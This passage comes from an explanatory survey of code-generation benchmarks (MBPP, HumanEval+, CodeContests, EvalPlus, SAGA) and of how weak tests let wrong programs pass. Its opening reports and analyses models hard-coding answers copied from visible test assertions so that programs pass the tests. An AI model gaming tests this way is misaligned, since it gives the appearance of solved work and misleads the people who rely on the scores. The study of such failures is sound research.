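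Austin and colleagues called this "interesting and perhaps somewhat alarming" but judged that it was rare. One of their reasons was an experiment in which they varied how many of the three assertions the model saw in its prompt:

| Assertions in the prompt | Tasks solved by at least one sample | Samples that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the function's name | 43.2% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 15.3% |
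| 2 | 59.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 16.8% |

A model can copy only the answers in its prompt, so if many of its passing programs were hard-coded, hiding two of the three assertions should have made those programs fail. The paper reports that showing three assertions instead of one led to only three more solved problems, but the percentages imply about 16 more of the 500 tasks, so "three problems" is probably an error for three percentage points.

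Even if hard-coding explained the whole difference, it would account for only 16 of the 292 tasks solved with three assertions, or about 5.5%. Some of the difference is probably due to chance, since the same model solved 59.6% of the tasks in the paper's main experiment. Some of it may also be legitimate, because an extra example can show what form the answer should take.

However, the experiment could miss the program that prompted the concern. If the one visible assertion was that 383 is a Woodall number, the model could write the same program again, and it would pass the two hidden tests because both expect False. The experiment misses hard-coding whenever the program's default answer is correct for the hidden tests, which is likely for yes-or-no questions.

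The other reason was the adversarial tests, since a hard-coded program fails on almost any new input that needs a different answer from its default. At least one program passed the new tests for 29 of the 33 solved tasks, so hard-coding alone probably accounts for at most four of the solved tasks. This is better evidence than the prompt experiment because it does not depend on which assertions were shown to the model, but it covers only 50 tasks and does not count hard-coded programs on tasks that also had a sound solution.

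Together, the two results make it likely that hard-coding was uncommon, but they do not give a rate for it. They do not apply to later models trained on test results, which need separate measurements. Rare hard-coding also does not mean that the tests were adequate, since the programs for task 11 were all wrong even though they copied nothing from the assertions.

### AlphaCode's audit of three benchmarks

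*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) presented a DeepMind system for programming contests. Contestants write programs that solve algorithmic puzzles within time and memory limits, and a server runs the programs on hidden tests to check them. AlphaCode sampled up to a million programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, and submitted at most ten of the rest.

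To train and evaluate the system, the team built a dataset called CodeContests, mostly from the contest website Codeforces. The site truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so many of the most demanding tests were missing from the raw data.

The team then checked how reliable the tests were. For each benchmark, they randomly chose 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted program for each problem. They looked for wrong programs and for programs that gave right answers but were too slow or used too much memory for the contest.

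| Benchmark | Programs sampled per problem | Average tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 10,000 | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 200 | 7.8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, raw | 1,000,000 | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 1,000,000 | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

HumanEval has no figure in the last column because most of its tasks set no time limit. On APPS and raw CodeContests, most accepted programs were wrong, as were most of GenProg's plausible patches. Only 6 of the 50 accepted programs from raw CodeContests were both correct and fast enough.

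APPS had nearly three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval but twice the rate of false positives, or wrong programs that passed the tests. Li and colleagues point out that a benchmark with a high average can still include problems with very few tests, and that many tests may check similar cases. APPS problems are also harder, and the model had 50 times as many attempts at each. Because of the false positives, the team treated earlier models' low scores on APPS as upper bounds.

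Each of the four rates of wrong programs comes from a sample of only 50, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 45–74% for APPS (30 wrong programs), 18–45% for HumanEval (15), 47–75% for raw CodeContests (31) and 0.5–14% for the final version (2). The samples are too small to show whether APPS or raw CodeContests was worse, but chance cannot plausibly explain the fall from 62% to 4% between the raw and final versions of CodeContests. The intervals also assume that the readers judged every program correctly. Any subtle faults they overlooked would make the reported rates too low.

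The 30% for HumanEval and the 12% for MBPP were counted differently. Suppose half of a task's 20 passing programs are wrong. Austin and colleagues would count the task as properly solved because at least one program passes the stricter tests. Someone reading one program at random, as in the AlphaCode audit, would find a false positive half the time. The 30% therefore does not mean that 30% of the solved HumanEval tasks had no correct program. Both figures are still of the same order as the largest drops in score that Liu and colleagues later measured with their enlarged HumanEval.

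### Why heavy sampling raises the rate

Li and colleagues note that fewer samples and easier problems both tend to lower the false positive rate. The final version of CodeContests had a much lower rate than APPS or HumanEval, even though its evaluation used harder problems and far more samples.

Sampling can have a very large effect even when the tests are good. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. On 20 of them the model writes a correct program once in ten tries, and on the other 80 it never does. The tests accept one in every 100,000 wrong programs.

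| Programs sampled per task | Tasks with a right program | Tasks with only wrong programs accepted | Share of solved tasks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 7.6 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 80 | 80% |

The tests are equally strict in every row. The share rises because only the tasks that the model cannot solve are left after 100 samples, which is the same explanation that Stroebl and colleagues gave for HumanEval. A rate like those in the audit therefore depends on the tests, the model, the problems and the number of samples, so a benchmark has no single false positive rate of this kind.

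It also differs from what Iyengar calls the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. In the example, that share is 0.001% throughout. Iyengar shows that selection works almost as well as with perfect tests as long as the number of samples multiplied by this share stays well below 1. The product is 0.001 at 100 samples, 0.1 at 10,000 and 10 at a million.

AlphaCode's results show how little a few example tests can establish after a million attempts. Validation problems had an average of 1.5 example tests. Fewer than 1% of the largest model's programs passed them, but 92% of the problems had at least one program that did. The team then ran ten of the passing programs for each problem on the hidden tests. These programs solved only 32% of the problems, or 34% with a better method of choosing the ten. Part of this gap arose because the ten sometimes left out a correct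 program that the model had found.

Li and colleagues used this limit of ten submissions for their main score, 10@k. The limit imitates the penalties that contestants receive for wrong submissions, and it prevents a system from trying a million programs against the hidden tests until one passes. The pass@k score has no such limit. Chen and colleagues described it as the result when the best of k samples "is picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests".

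The audit seems to have used programs from unlimited attempts. With ten submissions, the one-billion-parameter model solved only about 30 of the 117 validation problems, too few for a sample of 50. If so, AlphaCode's main scores probably included a lower rate of wrong programs than the audit suggests, since at most ten programs per problem could wrongly pass the tests.

### How the team generated new tests

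One Codeforces problem, called Backspace, gives two strings and asks whether someone could produce the second by typing the first and pressing the backspace key in place of some letters. The string "ababa" can become "ba" but cannot become "bb". For a problem like this, the procedure was as follows:

1. *Change an existing input at random.* The program that generated the tests flipped bits in binary inputs, raised or lowered integers, and swapped or replaced characters in strings. Replacing the last letter of "bb" with an "a" would turn a case with the answer NO into one with the answer YES.
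2. *Run 30 correct solutions on the new input.* CodeContests includes many programs that human contestants had submitted, with a record of which ones were correct.
3. *Keep the input only if all 30 solutions give the same output.* That output becomes the expected result.
4. *Repeat until there are 200 new tests*, or until the search has used ten hours of processor time. For 6.3% of problems, complicated input formats kept the procedure from reaching 200.
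5. *Remove problems whose tests are still too weak.* The validation and test sets kept only problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different expected outputs. Without this rule, a program that always prints YES could pass some problems.

Agreement between the solutions determines the expected output and also helps to remove invalid inputs. An input for the Backspace problem begins with the number of cases that follow. If a mutation raises that number without adding a case, some solutions will probably crash and others will print something arbitrary, so the 30 outputs will differ and the input will be dropped. Test generators in program repair recorded the output of one program known to be faulty, whereas here a wrong expected output would require 30 accepted programs to make the same mistake. This method needs many correct solutions for each problem, which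 contest websites have but MBPP, with one reference solution per task, does not.

The method suits problems with a single right answer. Li and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the validation problems had several. On these, correct solutions can give different outputs for a valid input, so the procedure is likely to discard that input. To grade programs on these problems, they compared each program's output with the one most human solutions gave, which meant rejecting some correct programs. They considered accepting any output that a human solution had produced, but found that this let through significantly more wrong programs.

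Removing problems that a constant answer could pass checked for tests that were too lenient. Chen and colleagues had earlier checked for the opposite fault when they collected training problems for Codex. They sampled 100 programs for each problem and discarded the problem if none passed, judging it either ambiguous or too hard. A problem with very weak tests would easily pass that filter.

### What the new tests caught and missed

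If tests were independent and random, a program wrong on 1% of inputs would pass 12 tests 89% of the time and 204 tests 13% of the time. Mutated inputs resemble the ones they came from, so the real gain per test should be smaller. The audit nevertheless found only two wrong programs out of 50. The team added tests and removed weak problems at the same time, and the published rates do not show how much each change contributed.

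Some gaps remain in benchmarks of this type. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes contest test suites as covering a limited part of the valid inputs, and gives an example of a wrong program that passed the tests but failed on a newly generated input.

The new tests were much less effective at rejecting slow programs than wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted programs from the final CodeContests, 21 gave right answers but were too slow, compared with 13 of 50 before. The number rose mainly because fewer of the accepted programs gave wrong answers. Among programs that gave right answers, the share that were too slow fell from 13 of 19 to 21 of 48, but with so few programs, it is uncertain whether the tests caught more slow programs.

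Mutation is poorly suited to finding slow programs because changing a few characters or numbers usually leaves an input about the same length. An inefficient program often fails only on very long inputs, which Codeforces had not shown in full. Such programs were common in Chen and colleagues' earlier evaluation of Codex. With 1,000 samples per problem, Codex solved 3.7% of the interview-level problems in APPS, and would have solved 7.9% if programs that timed out without giving a wrong answer had counted.

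To avoid these weaknesses, Li and colleagues also entered AlphaCode's programs in simulations of ten past Codeforces contests, each with more than 5,000 participants. Codeforces judged the programs with its complete tests and its own time limits. With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants, so its ability to solve contest problems did not depend on the gaps in CodeContests. However, the team considered this kind of evaluation too complex and unstable for a regular benchmark.

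## EvalPlus and the enlarged HumanEval and MBPP, from 2023

Until May 2023, HumanEval had nothing comparable to Codeforces's complete hidden tests. That month, Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which generates new test inputs for an existing benchmark and takes the expected results from the reference solution. They used it to build HumanEval+, which keeps HumanEval's 164 tasks but raises the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on HumanEval+.

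### How EvalPlus generates tests

HumanEval has one reference solution per task instead of the 30 human solutions that AlphaCode's team compared, so EvalPlus depends on that solution being right and needs another way to recognise invalid inputs. The procedure is as follows:

1. *Repair the reference solution.* Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all 164 of them, because they had found errors in the originals.
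2. *State which inputs are valid.* For 83 tasks, they wrote a *contract*, a set of assertions such as "n > 0" that every input must satisfy.
3. *Ask ChatGPT for about 30 seed inputs per task.* The prompt contains the reference solution, a random sample of the existing test inputs, and an instruction. Conference slides by EvalPlus (2023) show three kinds of instruction, asking for corner cases, difficult inputs and complex inputs.
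4. *Mutate the inputs.* EvalPlus picks an input at random from the pool of seeds, makes a small change, and adds the result to the pool if it satisfies the contract. It repeats this until it has 1,000 new inputs or an hour has passed.
5. *Compare outputs.* EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's program on every input, and fails the program if any output differs.

EvalPlus mutates each input according to its data type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1 from it, removes or repeats part of a string, and removes, repeats, inserts or changes items in a list. For example, it could turn the list [3, 2] into [3, 3, 2] or [3, 1]. It never turns a list into a number, so the function can usually accept the result. Since every new input joins the pool, repeated mutations can produce inputs very different from the original seed.

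Mutation works badly when an input must have a special structure. If a task requires a palindrome, changing one letter of "level" usually produces an invalid input. ChatGPT can read the reference solution and write new palindromes, but it is too slow and expensive to write a thousand inputs for every task. Half the tasks end up with more than 980 tests, but at least one still has only 12.

Contracts keep EvalPlus from failing correct programs over invalid inputs. Suppose a task asks for the nth prime number and the input is −1. The reference solution might return nothing while another correct program raises an error, and the task description does not specify which is right. Without a contract to rule out this input, EvalPlus would count the difference as a failure.

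A program's outputs must match those of the reference solution exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ slightly. On each test, the program may take up to four times as long as the reference solution, or 0.2 seconds if that is longer. HumanEval+ can therefore fail a program for being slow, so part of the fall in a model's score may be due to slow programs rather than wrong answers.

### An error that the original tests missed

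HumanEval's task 58 asks for the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program that found the common elements and sorted them, but then converted the sorted list to a Python set, which does not keep its elements in sorted order. The first three rows below are original tests, and the last is from HumanEval+.

| First list | Second list | Right answer | Program's answer |
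|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The program passes the original tests because of how Python stores small sets. The standard interpreter gives a small set eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and puts each whole number from 0 to 7 in the slot with the same number. The program reads the slots in order, so these numbers happen to come out sorted. The number 8 goes into slot 0, so it comes out before 1 and 6.

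In the three original tests shown, 8 is always in the first list but never in the second, so it is never a common element. As with the strings in MBPP's task 11, more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the fault.

### How far scores fell

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, counting each size of a model separately. The table shows some of their results with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text and so produces one fixed program per task.

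| Model | Original tests | HumanEval+ | Percentage points lost | Share of passing programs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 | 6% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 4.8 | 14% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 23% |
| StableLM 7B | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0 | 0% |

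The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 19.3% and 28.9% for randomly sampled programs. These are relative drops, like those in the last column. GPT-4 had the largest absolute drop, 12.2 percentage points, or 20 tasks.

The paper's text gives GPT-4's relative drop as 13.1%, but the scores in its table give 13.8%, a difference of one task. A sample run in the EvalPlus documentation shows GPT-4 at 76.8%, which gives 13.1%, so the figure in the text may come from another version of the tests.

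Giving a model more tries increased the drop in score for weak models and reduced it for strong ones. The next table uses randomly sampled programs, so its k = 1 scores differ from those with greedy decoding.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B, original tests | 18.4% | 39.8% | 66.8% |
| CodeGen-2B, HumanEval+ | 15.1% | 34.8% | 55.8% |
| ChatGPT, original tests | 69.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
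| ChatGPT, HumanEval+ | 62.5% | 82.1% | 91.1% |

With the added tests, CodeGen-2B's pass@k fell by 3.3 points at k = 1 and 11 at k = 100, while ChatGPT's fell by 6.9 and 2.9. In a hundred tries, ChatGPT writes a correct program for almost every task, so the wrong programs it also writes for those tasks don't affect pass@100. For many tasks, the only CodeGen-2B programs that pass the original tests are wrong.

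The extra tests also changed some rankings. With greedy decoding, WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT on the original tests, and Phind-CodeLlama was three tasks behind. On HumanEval+, WizardCoder-CodeLlama was two tasks ahead of ChatGPT and Phind-CodeLlama was six ahead. Liu and colleagues concluded that the two open models were actually better.

Their results with random sampling do not support this conclusion for WizardCoder-CodeLlama, which scored 54.5% on HumanEval+ against ChatGPT's 62.5%. Phind-CodeLlama did beat ChatGPT, but it had also done so on the original tests, by 71.6% to 69.4%. The team tried four randomness settings for the open models and reported the best result, but tried only one for ChatGPT. The paper's other reversals involve leads of a single task. HumanEval+ clearly changed the gaps between some models, but the evidence that it corrected their order is weak.

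Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, provide a partial check on these results. They collected one HumanEval program per task from each of six models, including GPT-4, and looked by hand for wrong programs among the roughly 420 that passed. They found 19, or about 4.5%. One converted numbers to another base but returned an empty string for zero instead of "0".

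HumanEval+ rejected about 60 programs from the same six models, or 14% of those that passed the original tests. The two studies probably used almost the same programs, since five of the six models had identical scores on the original tests. The people checking by hand may have overlooked many faults. HumanEval+ may also have rejected some programs that a reader would accept, because they were slow or the task description was unclear. If readers miss this many faults, AlphaCode's audit, which also relied on reading, may have underestimated the error rate.

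### A smaller suite that catches almost as much

Running hundreds of tests on every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues also produced HumanEval+ Mini, which averages 16.1 tests per task. They treated choosing the tests as a *set cover* problem, which means finding the fewest tests that together do everything the full suite does. Suppose test A catches wrong programs 1, 2 and 3, test B catches 3 and 4, and test C catches only 4. A greedy algorithm first picks A, which catches the most, and then B or C to catch program 4.

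The EvalPlus team compared three rules for choosing a subset of the tests. The subset had to cover the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite, catch the same mutants of that solution, or catch the same wrong programs written by language models. When evaluating a model, the team chose the tests without using that model's own programs, because a new model's errors aren't known in advance.

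| Tests used | Average tests per task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Plus tests that follow every branch | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Plus tests that catch mutant programs | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Plus tests that catch other models' errors | 13.8 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Plus tests chosen by all three rules | 16.1 | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

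Of the 20 GPT-4 programs that the full suite rejected, the branch rule caught 4, the mutant rule caught 9, and the rule based on other models' errors caught 16. This last rule added only about four tests per task to the original ones. That is slightly more than the other two rules added, but it is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Tests can cover every branch of the reference solution without exposing a case that a model's program doesn't handle. In task 58, any two lists with a common element can run the line that sorts the result, but only some of them expose a program that returns the result unsorted. Mutant programs are closer to real errors, but each contains one small change, such as "<" in place of "≤". Wang and colleagues found that most of the models' errors involved several lines and needed substantial rewriting. Other models' wrong programs are more useful because different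 models often fail on the same inputs.

This also limits the reduced suite. GPT-4 scored 1.8 points higher on it than on the full suite because three of its wrong programs passed the reduced suite and failed the full one. StarCoder and several other weak models scored the same on both. The reduced suite would inflate scores most for a new model that makes new kinds of mistakes.

### Errors in the reference solutions

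While rewriting HumanEval's reference solutions, Liu and colleagues compared the old and new versions on generated inputs. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

Task 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The original reference solution contains these lines:

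```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

The programmer meant to reject day 31 in April, June, September and November. Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the check day > 30 applies to every month, and the function rejects December 31, 1999. Brackets around the two conditions on the day would fix the error.

HumanEval's tests include no date that exposes the mistake, so the reference solution passed them. The error did little harm while people wrote the expected results by hand. If EvalPlus had used the faulty solution to generate expected results, it would have rejected correct programs whenever a test contained a date such as December 31. Program repair researchers had met the same risk when they generated tests from faulty software.

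The rewritten solutions also contained errors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?*, had a human expert write new solutions and test generators for 142 of the tasks. Under these tests, four of HumanEval+'s reference solutions gave wrong answers, compared with 11 of HumanEval's. Another 27 of HumanEval+'s solutions exceeded the time limit, but the limit was strict, at only twice the running time of the expert's optimized solution.

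Qiu and colleagues also show why many random tests may not be enough. They used the Fermat test, which quickly checks whether a number is prime but wrongly accepts a few non-primes, such as 561. Random inputs did not expose this error, but the expert's tests, which included known exceptions, did.

The EvalPlus team kept correcting the benchmark after its release. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists changes to the tests, contracts (the rules for valid inputs), task descriptions or reference solutions of 19 HumanEval+ tasks between versions 0.1.6 and 0.2.1 of the software. Most of these changes were corrections to contracts.

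### MBPP+

The team next enlarged MBPP, starting from the edited collection of about 427 tasks. According to the release notes, they checked the tasks by hand, kept 399, corrected faulty reference solutions, and raised the average number of tests per task from 3.1 to 108.5.

An early results file by EvalPlus gives these scores:

| Model | MBPP tests | MBPP+ tests | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
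| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5% | 70.7% | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5% | 69.7% | 12.8 |
| WizardCoder-Python 34B | 73.2% | 59.9% | 13.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 72.9% | 57.9% | 15.0 |

The losses were similar to GPT-4's on HumanEval+, and the order of the models did not change. GPT-4 Turbo was one point ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo under both sets of tests.

In April 2024, the team removed another 21 tasks because MBPP's own tests for them were wrong, which left 378. They told users to expect scores about 4 points higher on both the original and the enlarged tests. Scores would rise by about that much if models had failed nearly all of the removed tasks. For example, a score of 70.7% on 399 tasks means about 282 solved, and 282 out of 378 is 74.6%.

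False negatives in these tasks had therefore lowered models' scores by about 4 points, even though Austin and colleagues had edited the collection and the EvalPlus team had checked it again. Adding tests could not have fixed this, because a program still has to pass the original ones. In June 2024, EvalPlus corrected the reference solutions for three more tasks. Scores from before and after these changes are not directly comparable.

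### Why the estimates of 12%, 30% and 13% differ

Roughly 13% of GPT-4's passing programs failed the enlarged tests. This percentage, the 12% for MBPP, and the 30% from AlphaCode's audit of HumanEval were each counted differently.

| Estimate | What it counts | How it detects errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, Austin and colleagues | Solved tasks with no program left that passes | New tests written by hand | 4 of 33 tasks, up to 80 samples per task |
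| 30%, Li and colleagues | Wrong programs, reading one accepted program per solved task | People reading the code | 15 of 50 programs, 200 samples per task |
| About 13%, Liu and colleagues | Passing programs that fail the extra tests, with one program written per task | Generated tests and a time limit | 20 of 145 programs by GPT-4 |

Although both HumanEval figures concern single programs, they differ partly because AlphaCode's team used a one-billion-parameter model that was much weaker than GPT-4, and partly because the programs were chosen differently. Suppose a model writes 200 programs for each of two tasks. On the easy task, 190 pass and all of them are correct. On the hard task, two pass and both are wrong. If someone reads one passing program from each task, half of those read are wrong, but only about 1% of all 192 passing programs are wrong.

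In AlphaCode's audit, a hard task that the model passed twice in 200 attempts counted as much as an easy one. When the model writes only one program per task, as in GPT-4's result, a hard task usually produces no passing program and so does not affect the share of passing programs that are wrong.

The drop in score can change with k, even for the same model and tests. HumanEval+ removed about 10% of ChatGPT's score at k = 1, but about 3% at k = 100, where a task counts as solved if any program passes. The 12% drop for MBPP was measured more like the k = 100 figure, but it came from a much weaker model and only four tasks that no longer counted as solved, so it does not show that MBPP's tests were worse than HumanEval's.

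### The claim to be first

Liu and colleagues inaccurately describe themselves as "the first to study the test inadequacy problem in current programming benchmarks". Austin and colleagues had already studied the problem in MBPP, and AlphaCode's team had studied it in HumanEval and two other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues cite both papers, but as sources of benchmarks and models.

Earlier researchers had checked only small samples from MBPP and HumanEval. Liu and colleagues enlarged the tests for every HumanEval task, measured the effect on many models, and found errors in the reference solutions. They also released the tests and the models' programs so other researchers could repeat the evaluation and score new models. EvalPlus's most important contribution was probably turning a one-time estimate of error into a benchmark that people could use.

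### Where the benchmarks stand in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, HumanEval's original tests no longer distinguished the leading models well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 39 models on 14 benchmarks, including HumanEval, up to December 2025, and treats scores above 90% as too close to the ceiling to separate models. GPT-4 had already scored 88.4% on HumanEval in 2023.

HumanEval+ scores have now reached the same range. In June 2026, the *HumanEval+ Leaderboard* on LLM Stats, a website that collects model scores, ranked Phi 4 Reasoning first with 92.9%, Phi 4 Reasoning Plus second with 92.3% and Granite 3.3 8B Base third with 86.1%. The first two have only 14 billion parameters each. The list covers just ten models and is not a controlled comparison, but the leading companies' 2026 flagship models are absent from the top places. Their developers have probably stopped reporting HumanEval+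 scores because much smaller models can exceed 90%.

If two models score near 93% on 164 tasks and their errors are independent, a gap of less than about 5 or 6 points could easily be due to chance. The two Phi models are 0.6 points apart, which is one task. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) similarly measures saturation by comparing the spread of the top models' scores with the statistical uncertainty. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench is highly saturated by that measure, with a spread of 3.9 points among the top models, even though its developers keep updating it.

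The gap between scores on the original and enlarged tests must also have become smaller for the best models. A model with 92.9% on HumanEval+ fails 7.1% of the tasks, so it can have lost at most 7.1 points to the extra tests, compared with GPT-4's 12.2 in 2023. Some of the remaining failures may also come from faulty tasks. If the four wrong reference solutions that Qiu and colleagues found were still in use, they could lower a perfect model's score by up to 2.4 points.

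The 2023 results already gave reason to doubt EvalPlus's recommendation to look at the size of the drop in score, which assumes that a smaller drop indicates more careful code. StableLM lost nothing because it solved only four tasks, while GPT-4 lost the most points and still had the highest score on HumanEval+. The drop can help compare two models with similar original scores, such as ChatGPT and Phind-CodeLlama, but among the highest-scoring models it is now too small to be a reliable guide.

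The benchmarks are still useful for weaker models and for models early in their training. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of pretraining (the first stage of training a language model), lists HumanEval, EvalPlus and MBPP among its coding tests. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *EvalPlus Leaderboard* ranked Kimi K2 Base first of only four models, with 80.3%. Scores in this range leave more room for differences between models.

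Adding tests does not correct for a model having seen the tasks in training, because a model that has memorized a correct solution will pass whether a task has ten tests or 764. HumanEval+ uses the same problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and according to its leaderboard notes, EvalPlus leaves it to model developers to keep those problems out of their training data.

Models that could pass the tests still had room to improve the speed of their programs. In Qiu and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4 wrote a correct program for 83% of the tasks, but its average efficiency score was only 0.454, where 1 matches the expert's solutions. EvalPlus also added an efficiency benchmark, EvalPerf, in version 0.3.1, which was released in October 2024 and was still the latest version in September 2026. EvalPerf compares how many processor instructions correct programs need on 118 tasks from HumanEval+ and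 MBPP+.

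## Measuring the quality of generated tests, 2024–2026

The EvalPlus team's reduced suite, with about 16 tests per task, rejected nearly as many wrong programs as the full suite of 764. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of how well a benchmark grades programs. From 2024, researchers increasingly measured test suites directly, by running them on programs known to be right or wrong. Language models now wrote many of the tests, so researchers also had to ask where the expected results came from.

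### Four measures of a test suite

Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year, and this is the reference solution:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The first table shows the results of running this solution, three wrong programs and two mutants on five tests. The right answer is in brackets after each year.

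| Program | 2023 (no) | 2024 (yes) | 1900 (no) | 2000 (yes) | 1800 (no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Always answers no | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Accepts every fourth year | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Accepts every fourth year except all century years | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Mutant: last "==" changed to "!=" | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
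| Mutant: 400 changed to 200 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The second table reports the four usual measures for different test suites. Line coverage is the share of the reference solution's lines that the tests run at least once, and branch coverage is the share of its possible decision outcomes that the tests exercise. A suite's *mutation score* is the share of mutants it catches.

| Test suite | Tests | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Lines run | Mutants caught |
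|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 2 | all | 1 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Every year from 2001 to 2099 | 99 | all | 1 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| 2024, 1900 and 2000 | 3 | all | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| 2024, 1800 and 2000 | 3 | all | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| 2024 and 1900, wrongly expecting "yes" for 1900 | 2 | none | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |

The 99 tests do no better than two tests because the range contains no century year. Full coverage is not enough either, since the tests for 1900 and 1800 run the same lines but only the test for 1800 exposes the second mutant.

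The suite in the last row catches both mutants, even though it rejects every correct program and accepts one wrong program. Researchers therefore usually discard tests that the reference solution fails before counting the mutants or wrong programs that the remaining tests catch.

### Why more tests stop helping

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, collected 1,840 recent contest problems and an average of about 37 wrong human submissions for each. Their *detection rate* is the average share of wrong programs that a test suite rejects. *Verifier accuracy*, a stricter measure, is the share of problems for which the suite rejects every known wrong program.

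The first method was to generate random inputs and compute the expected results with a correct solution. The detection rate rose quickly as tests were added, then levelled off. On problems from the contest website AtCoder, 100 tests rejected 82.9% of the wrong programs, but rejected every wrong program for only 21.9% of the problems.

Ma and colleagues explain this by the correlation between similar tests, and estimate that n tests are worth only this many independent ones:

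n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the tests' results. If each test has a probability p of exposing the fault, the suite exposes it with a probability of about 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff. For p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, ten tests expose the fault 69% of the time and 100 tests 87%. Increasing n further cannot raise n_eff above 1/ρ, which is 10 in this example, so the probability stays below 89.3%.

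This limit is approximate because the formula for n_eff comes from survey sampling, where it describes the precision of an average. A generator that can produce every valid input will eventually expose any fault. The limit fits generators that keep producing inputs from the same part of the range, such as the years from 2001 to 2099.

The team built SAGA to get more varied tests. It shows a language model correct and wrong human submissions and asks it to write scripts that generate test inputs. A correct solution is then run on those inputs to produce the expected outputs. The next table compares methods on 270 problems, with 50 tests each.

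| Method | Wrong programs rejected | Problems with every wrong program rejected |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain, in which a model writes inputs and outputs | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| EvalPlus | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |

SAGA may have an advantage here because it uses wrong submissions to the same problems, but a version that analysed only correct submissions still rejected 88.0% of the wrong programs. The problems had about 41 wrong programs each, so if SAGA's misses had been spread evenly, it would have caught every wrong program for fewer than 2% of problems. It did so for 32.6%, which means the misses were concentrated in certain problems.

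Ma and colleagues also examined LiveCodeBench's own tests for 101 AtCoder problems. With 40 tests per problem, the tests rejected 78.9% of the wrong programs. Only 54% of the tests added a new pattern of failures, while the others repeated an earlier test's pattern or caught nothing. Separately, the team submitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a programming practice website with its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

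### Which wrong programs to use

The detection rate also depends on which wrong programs are in the collection. If 90 of 100 wrong programs make the same obvious mistake, a suite that catches only that mistake scores 90%.

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TestCase-Eval, a benchmark that uses 100,000 wrong human submissions, 200 for each of 500 Codeforces problems from 2024. It has two tasks. In the first, a model reads the problem and writes up to 20 inputs, and its score is the share of wrong programs that at least one input exposes. In the second, the model also sees one wrong program and must write a single input that makes it fail.

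| | One input, program not shown | 20 inputs, program not shown | One input for a program shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
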